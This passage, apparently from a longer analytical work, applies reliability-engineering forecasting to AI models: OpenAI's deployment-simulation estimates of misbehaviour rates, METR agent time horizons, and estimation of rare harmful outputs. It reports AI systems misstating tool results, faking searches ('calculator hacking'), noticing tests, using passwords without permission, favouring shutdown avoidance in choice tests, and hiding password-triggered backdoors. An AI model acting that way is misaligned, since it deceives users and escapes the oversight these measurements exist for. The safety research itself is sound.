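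Hardware engineers have no close equivalent to testing a new AI model on recorded use of an old one before release. They would have to run a new radio through the old radio's recorded service, at normal stress, before selling it. Like a handbook rate, the forecast requires no theory of why failures happen. But it is based on failures of the new product itself, whereas a handbook rate is based on failures of older parts.

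The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were harmful content or harmful handling of vulnerable users, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as misstating what a tool had returned. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, software that calls the models directly, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to this use of their data, so the rates describe only part of the models' use.

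### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 from Williams and colleagues, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, compare the forecast's error with the error of assuming that the previous model's rate would continue.

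| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Forecast error | Error if no change assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | 5.1× |
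| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and acts as though it had run a search. The forecast was that this behaviour would almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

The simulation's forecasts were not clearly better than assuming no change across all 20 behaviours. The simulation did better on 11 of them, but its average score was slightly worse, and the registered test did not support the claim that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). The median error of the no-change rule, calculated from the same table, is also about 1.5. The simulation predicted 15 of the 20 rates to within a factor of two, and the no-change rule predicted 13.

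Williams and colleagues put more weight on behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change rule in 8 of 11 cases. Those are the cases a developer most needs to know about. But nobody can identify them before release, and selecting them afterwards biases the comparison against the no-change rule, which is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one.

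The simulation has a clearer advantage in predicting the direction of change, which the no-change rule cannot predict. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing safety test, a set of challenging prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 and the challenging prompts in seven. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

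The challenging prompts work somewhat like an accelerated life test, so their results have to be converted into a rate for normal use. Williams and colleagues did this by fitting a line for each behaviour through the results of three earlier models. GPT-5.4 passed every prompt about non-violent crime, and the line gave a forecast of 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 11.4. When a test produces no failures, the forecast depends on the conversion formula, as it does for electronic parts.

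### What the team fixed in advance

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule on 6 March 2026. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. (The paper places the first registration before the release, but its dates for the measurement period imply a release on 5 March.)

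The March forecasts did not beat either baseline at the usual 5% level. The April forecasts beat the challenging-prompt baseline (p = 0.006), but Williams and colleagues then found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After both were corrected, the evidence of an advantage over the challenging-prompt baseline was weaker (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

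OpenAI tested its own method on its own models, using private data that outsiders cannot check. Its staff did publish the unfavourable results and the corrections, which makes the rest more believable. The same graders also counted misbehaviour before and after release, so if they miss half of all fabricated facts both times, the forecast can still match the observed rate. The agreement is therefore good evidence that replayed conversations resemble real ones, but weaker evidence that the measured rates of misbehaviour are accurate.

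### Where the errors came from

To separate the causes of error, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would reproduce the rate seen in use, so any difference comes from the replay, for example from web searches that return different results the second time. Such differences explained most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That would be an improvement, but OpenAI still has to show it with a new forecast. OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), described the process as "still experimental" and some of its biases as significant.

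Unlike capacitors, language models can recognise a test and behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from an evaluation. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests. Replaying conversations seems to have largely solved this problem for ordinary chat.

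Unlike a handbook, the replay can also expose a kind of failure that the old model never had. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated search of GPT-5.1's simulated replies would have found it before release. However, the evidence is limited to one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private records. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and counted instances of 19 kinds of misbehaviour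 in the replies.

The forecasts were rougher but still useful. About 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the rate in use, and the correlation was 0.65. For the three models that both studies forecast, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts made with WildChat also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

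Predictions from the public data were least accurate for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. A few extreme cases probably dominate that figure, because the average error over all eight kinds of deceptive behaviour was only 3.6-fold. The public data predicted the six behaviours poorly because two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

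A public set of conversations could also give buyers a common basis for comparing suppliers, which procurement agencies once wanted from MIL-HDBK-217. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in results from Petri, a testing tool from the rival developer Anthropic, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.97). Both rankings come from tests, so their agreement does not show that either matches failure rates in use. The judge was an OpenAI model, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured related models.

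### Why common failures are easier to forecast

The median error of 1.5 is much smaller than the handbooks' errors. Their median ratios of observed to predicted MTBF were about 4 and 5 in two earlier comparisons. Much of the accuracy probably comes from an easier forecasting problem, since assuming no change also gives a median error of about 1.5. OpenAI looked a few weeks ahead, had just watched a similar model serve the same users, and counted failures in the same way before and after. The handbook predictions had to cover years of service in new equipment, and the people who later counted the failures often defined them differently.

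The behaviours were also common enough to count. The table shows what can be learned from 200,000 replies, which is about the number of conversations taken from each of the three earlier models.

| True rate | Expected failures in the sample | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 100,000 | 200 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.02 | 98% |

In the first row, chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by about 14% either way. In the last row, a developer would almost certainly see no failures, and by the zero-failure rule could claim only that the rate is below about 1 in 67,000. OpenAI puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about one failure in 200,000 messages. The limit was higher for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed their search would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, which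 let them rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000.

Graders' mistakes also matter more when failures are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000. If the true failure rate is 100 in 100,000, these mistakes raise the measured rate by 1%. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, there would be 100 false alarms for every real failure, and people would have to read every flagged reply. A rate of 1 in 10 million still matters if the failure is severe, because a service that handles a billion messages a day would have 100 such failures daily.

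### Extrapolating to rarer failures

One way past this floor is to measure small probabilities directly and extrapolate from them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the fact that a query that gets a safe reply once still has some probability of getting a harmful one. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific harmful text from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the model to produce it.

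Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues converted each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assumed that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard forms that the extremes of large samples tend to take. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the assumption makes the tail a straight line:

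log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in a test. To forecast the worst of n queries, it sets S(ψ) to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts the result back into a probability.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1 in 100 each have at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a harmful reply, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 at least a 1 in 10,000 chance. In base-10 logarithms, −log p then falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds.

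| Most dangerous share of queries | Chance of a harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (test) | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 (test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

A tester who collected one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful replies. But among 100,000 queries, one would probably produce the harmful reply about once in 60 attempts. As with activation energies, small errors grow in extrapolation. If the second row were 1 in 30,000, the last row would be about 1 in 310, so a threefold error in the test would become a fivefold error in the forecast.

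Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on versions of its Claude models. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the queries, and compared the forecasts with the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is the worse mistake for safety, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit.

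The method did better on choices between two actions. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model many different standing instructions, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and measured how likely it was to pick an answer in which it sought power or avoided shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest such probability were off by 0.05 on average. They caution that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

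These deployments were all simulated, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. The extrapolation assumes this, but people who want dangerous instructions will change their queries until something works. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude more queries than the test, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day. Nobody appears to have since published a check of the tail fit against a real deployment.

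Later work has improved the measurement of small probabilities instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), by Rico Angell and colleagues, describes how to alter a model's internal activity so that it often produces harmful replies, and then correct for the alteration. The method weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives harmful replies half the time, and the original is 100,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's rate is 1 in 200,000. This resembles an accelerated test in which engineers can calculate the acceleration factor for each failure instead of assuming it. But it gives the risk for only one chosen query, so a developer still has to know which queries users will send.

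### New users, new tools and new models

Deployment Simulation also depends on future conversations resembling past ones. A new feature, a news event or the start of a school term can change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more between weeks with the same model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations to reduce the error from such shifts. That would not help with a new tool, because past conversations contain no examples of its use. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, so it leaves out how users respond to the new model, though early trials with several replies gave no clear improvement.

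An agent's tasks are harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read files, change them or contact other computers, and each result affects the next step. Restoring every outside system to its earlier state is often impractical, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and a record of the original task.

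In the main study, a judge model saw a real and a simulated version of the same task. It mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no such help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. Realism was lower when OpenAI simulated its own programmers using GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the simulated version passed as real 42.6% of the time, and that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated tasks, against 0.76% in the original records.

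In that simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, such as using a password without permission, and 73 by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is too large to be chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown awareness of a test. However, comparing two models in the same simulation is easier to get right than predicting a failure rate. OpenAI published the card on the day of release, so the forecast still needs checking against real use. OpenAI had already found that summer that testing before release can miss failures. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in new ways that earlier evaluations had missed.

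Models also change faster than anyone can build up a record of them. OpenAI released at least seven models in the 13 months from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5.1 after only about four weeks. The failure rates don't follow a trend that a forecaster could extend, either. In the data from Williams and colleagues, hateful content rose from 11.4 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 38.0, fell to 17.8, then rose to 39.0 with GPT-5.4. In its safety report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users had asked for.

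A developer can repeat the replay for each new model in far less time than it takes to collect field failures for a handbook, but checking a forecast still takes weeks of real use. The team that forecast GPT-5.4's failure rates did not look at the outcomes until 21 April 2026, two days before OpenAI published its safety report for GPT-5.5.

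## Whether AI agents fail at a constant rate

OpenAI's forecasts of undesired behaviour counted failures per reply. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, so its users also need to know how the chance of failure grows with the task's length. Since 2025, several researchers have applied survival curves from reliability engineering to this question, and the dispute over the constant hazard rate has come up again.

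### METR's time horizon

Nearly all the data come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person between one second and 30 hours. They paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. They then had each AI agent try each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

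p(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^b]

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls. Statisticians call the curve log-logistic. The chance is 50% at t = h, which METR calls the agent's 50% time horizon. This horizon was about 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

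An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A hazard rate for an agent is therefore a rate per minute that the work would take a person, not per minute of the agent's running time.

### Ord's half-life

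Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, however much of the task it has already done. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, as the survival of an electronic part does over time under MIL-HDBK-217, and the 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

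Ord's explanation is close to Lusser's product rule, with the small steps of a long task in place of parts. His model has one fewer constant to fit than METR's two-constant curve, and he judged that it fitted about as well overall. It also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with 15 minutes from METR's curve. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

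A constant hazard fitted the human results less well. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord puts the prediction at 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours.) Ord thought people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or that the figures might combine results from people of different ability.

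### Hamilton's Weibull fit

Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Every model had a shape parameter below 1, which would ordinarily mean a falling hazard. The shape parameter was about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazards than older ones, but their shape parameters were no closer to the human value.

The table shows what these shapes imply when the 50% horizon is one hour.

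| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Weibull, shape 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A lower shape parameter means more success on long tasks and less on short ones. Nobody can read a question in 0.04 seconds, so the last column implies that people never reach 99% success on tasks like these. This has some support in the records of Kwa and colleagues, where skilled people succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks of 30 seconds or less.

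Hamilton's result changed Ord's mind. In February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. He gave little weight to the better fit, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

However, the Weibull curve did not clearly fit better than METR's log-logistic curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for seven others, and the two gave nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. At 99%, Ord reports, the Weibull horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. If the Weibull horizon is three seconds, as in the table, the log-logistic horizon is about a minute. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull on general grounds but concludes that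 the 99% horizon is "deeply uncertain". Rival models of gate-oxide breakdown raised the same difficulty.

### Why the curve cannot show how the hazard changes

Hamilton and Ord both took a falling curve across tasks as evidence that the hazard falls within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that the curve cannot support this conclusion because the tasks differ in difficulty. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task, as in Proschan's pooled records of aircraft air conditioners. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

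Suppose that at every task length, the agent has a half-life of three hours on half the tasks and 20 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate would be 77% at 15 minutes, 46% at one hour, 32% at two hours, 20% at four hours and 8% at eight hours. These figures are within about four percentage points of the Weibull column with shape 0.6, although the hazard never falls during any task.

The hazard could even rise within every task. Zhao shows that a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 is compatible with any shape of 0.6 or more inside the tasks, including shapes above 1, which mean a rising hazard, provided that the tasks vary enough in difficulty. Testing more tasks or timing them more accurately would not remove the ambiguity. This is the most secure part of Zhao's paper because the mathematics is old and fairly easy to check. The paper is a recent single-author preprint that other researchers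 have had little time to examine. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the derivation and wrote the code, and reports personally checking the proofs and results.

### What repeated runs add

If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, it might have a 50% chance on each one, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the rest. Running each task once cannot distinguish these cases, but running each task twice can. Both runs succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

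Whether the agents METR tested succeed seems to depend partly on the task and partly on chance. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks near GPT-5's time horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and the chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes humans.

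Zhao uses this agreement between runs to test for a constant hazard. The reasoning has four steps:

1. If a task has a constant hazard λ, one run of length t succeeds with probability e^(−λt).
2. Two separate runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on a task of the same kind that is twice as long.
3. This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so it is true of their average. In the mixture above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 32% of the time, which is the single-run rate at two hours.
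4. If the hazard rises during a task, doubling the length more than doubles the accumulated risk, so the matching single task is less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the matching task is more than twice as long.

The ratio between the two lengths is 2^(1/k), where k is the Weibull shape parameter within a task. The ratio is 3.2 when k is 0.6, 2 when k is 1 (a constant hazard), and 1.4 when k is 2.

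### Results on METR's two task suites

Zhao applied the test to both of METR's public releases, the original suite of 170 tasks and a newer one of 228. The suites share 155 tasks, so the newer one is not an independent check. For GPT-5 on the older suite, two runs both succeeded about as often as one run on a task 1.2 times as long (95% interval 1.1 to 1.4). A constant hazard would give a ratio of 2, so the lower ratio points to a rising hazard. The table gives the number of leading models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, whose whole interval lay below 2.

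| Runs compared | Older suite | Newer suite |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started in different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row guards against exaggerating the rise, since runs launched together may share a faulty server, which would make them agree more often. The older suite passes this check better than the newer one, where only five leading models had enough runs in separate batches.

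The third row is more worrying, because the result disappears in the newer suite when Zhao leaves out tasks whose human times are estimates. These include many of the longest tasks, since people had completed timed attempts at only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Leaving them out widens the intervals, but the typical estimate also changed. Across all the models that Zhao could analyse in the newer suite, the median ratio was 1.6 with every task, 1.7 with measured times and almost 2.0 with estimated times. Mixing tasks timed in different ways may therefore have created part of the apparent rise.

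If the data clearly showed a falling hazard for a model, that model's interval would lie entirely above 2. No model's interval did so in any of the main analyses. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, not as evidence against one.

All these results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm:

- Runs of the same task succeed or fail independently, once the task's difficulty for the agent is fixed.
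- Difficulty varies as much among long tasks as among short ones.
- Average success follows the log-logistic curve.
- The choice of which tasks to repeat or leave out does not distort the comparison.
- A short task behaves like the opening part of a long one.

Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt the log-logistic curve. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve, and found it nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was barely harder for an agent than a five-minute one. The last assumption is the hardest to accept, because METR's tasks are separate projects and nobody has observed the same task at two lengths. Without it, Zhao's result means only that difficulty for agents grows more than proportionally with human time. A four-hour task may be a harder kind of task than four one-hour tasks, even if the agent does not become more likely to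 make a mistake as it works.

### Using the curves

Within the range of the data, the log-logistic and Weibull curves give nearly the same estimate of how often an agent will finish two-hour tasks like METR's. A manager who only wants that estimate does not need to know which curve is right or why the agent fails. The cause matters for deciding what to do about the failures, since a second run can succeed after a random error but not on a task that the agent always fails.

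The curves are least reliable at the high success rates that most users need. By the zero-failure rule, an agent would have to complete about 300 different tasks of a given length without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it succeeds on at least 99% of tasks of that length. METR's newer suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Repeating a few tasks many times would not make up for the shortage, because repeated runs so often agree. At 99%, a few wrongly scored tasks could also determine the result. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Even the 50% horizons depend on how analysts fit the curve. When METR (2026) corrected one modelling mistake, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

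Experimenters have to vary the length of the same task to find out how the hazard changes during it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with simple addition in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best in this test had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, and it fell further when they planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. Even with an error-free record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the hazard of a first mistake had risen.

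Earlier mistakes did not affect models that reason before they answer, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Whether the hazard rate rises or falls may therefore depend on the kind of model. Unlike real projects, the addition task also involved no planning and offered few chances to notice and repair an error.

Zhao proposes the same kind of test on realistic work. Agents would make many attempts at the first 15 minutes, the first hour and the full four hours of a project, measured by how long the work takes a human. Suppose that 80% of runs on one project complete the first hour of work correctly. If the hazard is constant, about 41% would complete all four hours correctly. A clearly higher share would mean that the hazard falls as the work goes on, and a clearly lower share would mean that it rises. Because every run would be on the same project, differences in difficulty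 between projects could not explain the result.

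## Predicting an AI model's failures from its internal workings

Ord and Hamilton fitted curves to agents' success rates, and OpenAI counted bad replies in replayed conversations. Neither method required a theory of what goes wrong inside a model. A physics-of-failure method for AI models would start from the internal process that produces a bad reply and calculate how often that process will occur in use.

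### What such a prediction would need

Physics of failure depends on four things that engineers have, at least roughly, for a solder joint, but that nobody yet has for a large language model.

| Requirement | Solder joint | Large language model today |
|---|---|---|
| A list of failure mechanisms | Fatigue, corrosion and others that laboratories have found in failed joints | No agreed list |
| A model linking each mechanism to its conditions | The Coffin-Manson relation, for fatigue | Nothing comparable; the best calculations cover small or untrained networks |
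| Parameters that engineers can measure | Height, stiffness, thermal expansion | Every weight, exactly, but with little idea of what most of them do |
| Known loads | Temperature cycles, specified or measured | Records of recent conversations, mostly available only to the developer |

Developers have lists of failure modes, such as fabricated facts and calculator hacking. As with an open circuit in hardware, the same mode can have several causes. A model might invent a date because it never learned the right one, or because it learned the date but failed to retrieve it. These two failures would occur on different questions and need different remedies.

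Learned systems meet the third requirement less fully than they appear to, because a measurement helps only if someone knows how the measured quantity affects the failure. An engineer can calculate the strain in a joint from its height, but a researcher can learn almost nothing from a single weight among billions, because its effect depends on all the others.

### The case for looking inside

Even so, learned systems are easier to examine than hardware in some ways. A developer can read every weight in a model, and so can anyone else if the developer publishes them, whereas a chip maker's customers struggle to find out the current density in a metal line. All copies of a model are identical, so a physics-of-failure analysis of the model itself can largely skip one of its five steps, finding out how much the inputs vary from unit to unit. Tests also don't wear out a model, while an engineer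 who cracks a solder joint can't restore it and test it again under a slightly different load. A researcher can run the same input through a model a million times, stop halfway through a run, change one internal value and see what difference it makes.

The main appeal of calculating from a model's weights is that it might give the probability of a failure that has never appeared in a test. OpenAI could not measure rates below about one in 200,000 messages by replaying conversations, and extrapolating to rarer failures from the tail of a test's results works only if the tail keeps its shape beyond the observed data.

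Predicting a failure might also help to prevent it. Ordinary training corrects only the mistakes that occur during training, so a disastrous reply that never occurs there goes uncorrected. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The estimator would have to stay accurate during that training. Otherwise the training could lower the estimate without making the model safer, much as a contractor can meet a required MTBF on paper.

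### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on problems with known answers. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, which are processing stages that run in sequence. The largest commercial models have many more. Wu and Hilton generated artificial inputs by choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) independently. These inputs included strings of hexadecimal characters and random Spanish words. The task was to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the model's first choice for what comes next.

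Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They picked target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would produce the target less than once on average, even for the most common targets.

Wu and Hilton compared two families of methods. The first, importance sampling, is also the basis of the method by Angell and colleagues. To make the target more likely, Wu and Hilton altered the inputs instead of the model, then applied the same correction. Suppose the target appears only when two particular tokens both occur in the input, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that its true probability is 1 in 100 million. If the altered distribution raises each token's probability to 1 in 10, 1 input in 100 succeeds, and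 each success has a weight of (0.0001/0.1)², or 1 in a million. Multiplying the two gives the true probability of 1 in 100 million, based on about 650 successes instead of none. One of Wu and Hilton's two versions altered each position in the input separately, and the other searched for combinations of tokens that work together.

The second family, activation extrapolation, works without finding an input that produces the target. In a method called quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), Wu and Hilton recorded the model's internal state just before it chose a token, and split each state into a part that favoured the target and a remainder. If the two parts are independent, any first part can be paired with any remainder, so 65,000 recorded states give 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target. As a baseline, they also fitted a bell curve to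 the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Both versions of importance sampling did better than QLD. QLD did better than the bell curve, which was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token. The version of importance sampling that altered each position separately worked better on the smaller models, and the version that searched for combinations worked better on the larger ones.

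This ranking may not hold for harder problems. Importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but we can still estimate the code's probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. It would be similarly hard to find an input that triggers misbehavior in a model that misbehaves only when it sees a secret password.

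The ranking also depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

Lower scores are better, and an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Importance sampling often produced estimates of zero, which have no finite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They repeated the test with a score that stays finite at zero and so needs no adjustment. Importance sampling still often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which a safety auditor might read as no risk. QLD's estimates were usually too high.

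They also tried a new method, which breaks one very unlikely event into a chain of likelier ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those in which the target comes closest to being the model's output, copies and slightly alters them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. If half the states survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A weakness of the new method is that some of the altered states may not correspond to any text that a user could type.

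All this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, tested on random inputs and single-token outputs. Wu and Hilton concede that a developer who feared one particular token could filter it out. The failures that matter usually develop over a whole reply or a series of actions.

### Calculating from the weights alone

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. (This Wu is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton.) They studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. The weights were random, as they are before training. Each estimate was for one particular network, averaged over random inputs that follow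 a bell curve.

The method, called cumulant propagation, tracks a description of all the inputs at once:

1. Describe the inputs by their averages, their spreads and the correlations between them.
2. Calculate how the first table of weights changes that description. This step follows exact rules.
3. Approximate how the fixed function changes it, using a series of polynomials cut off after a few terms.
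4. Repeat for each layer until the description covers the outputs.

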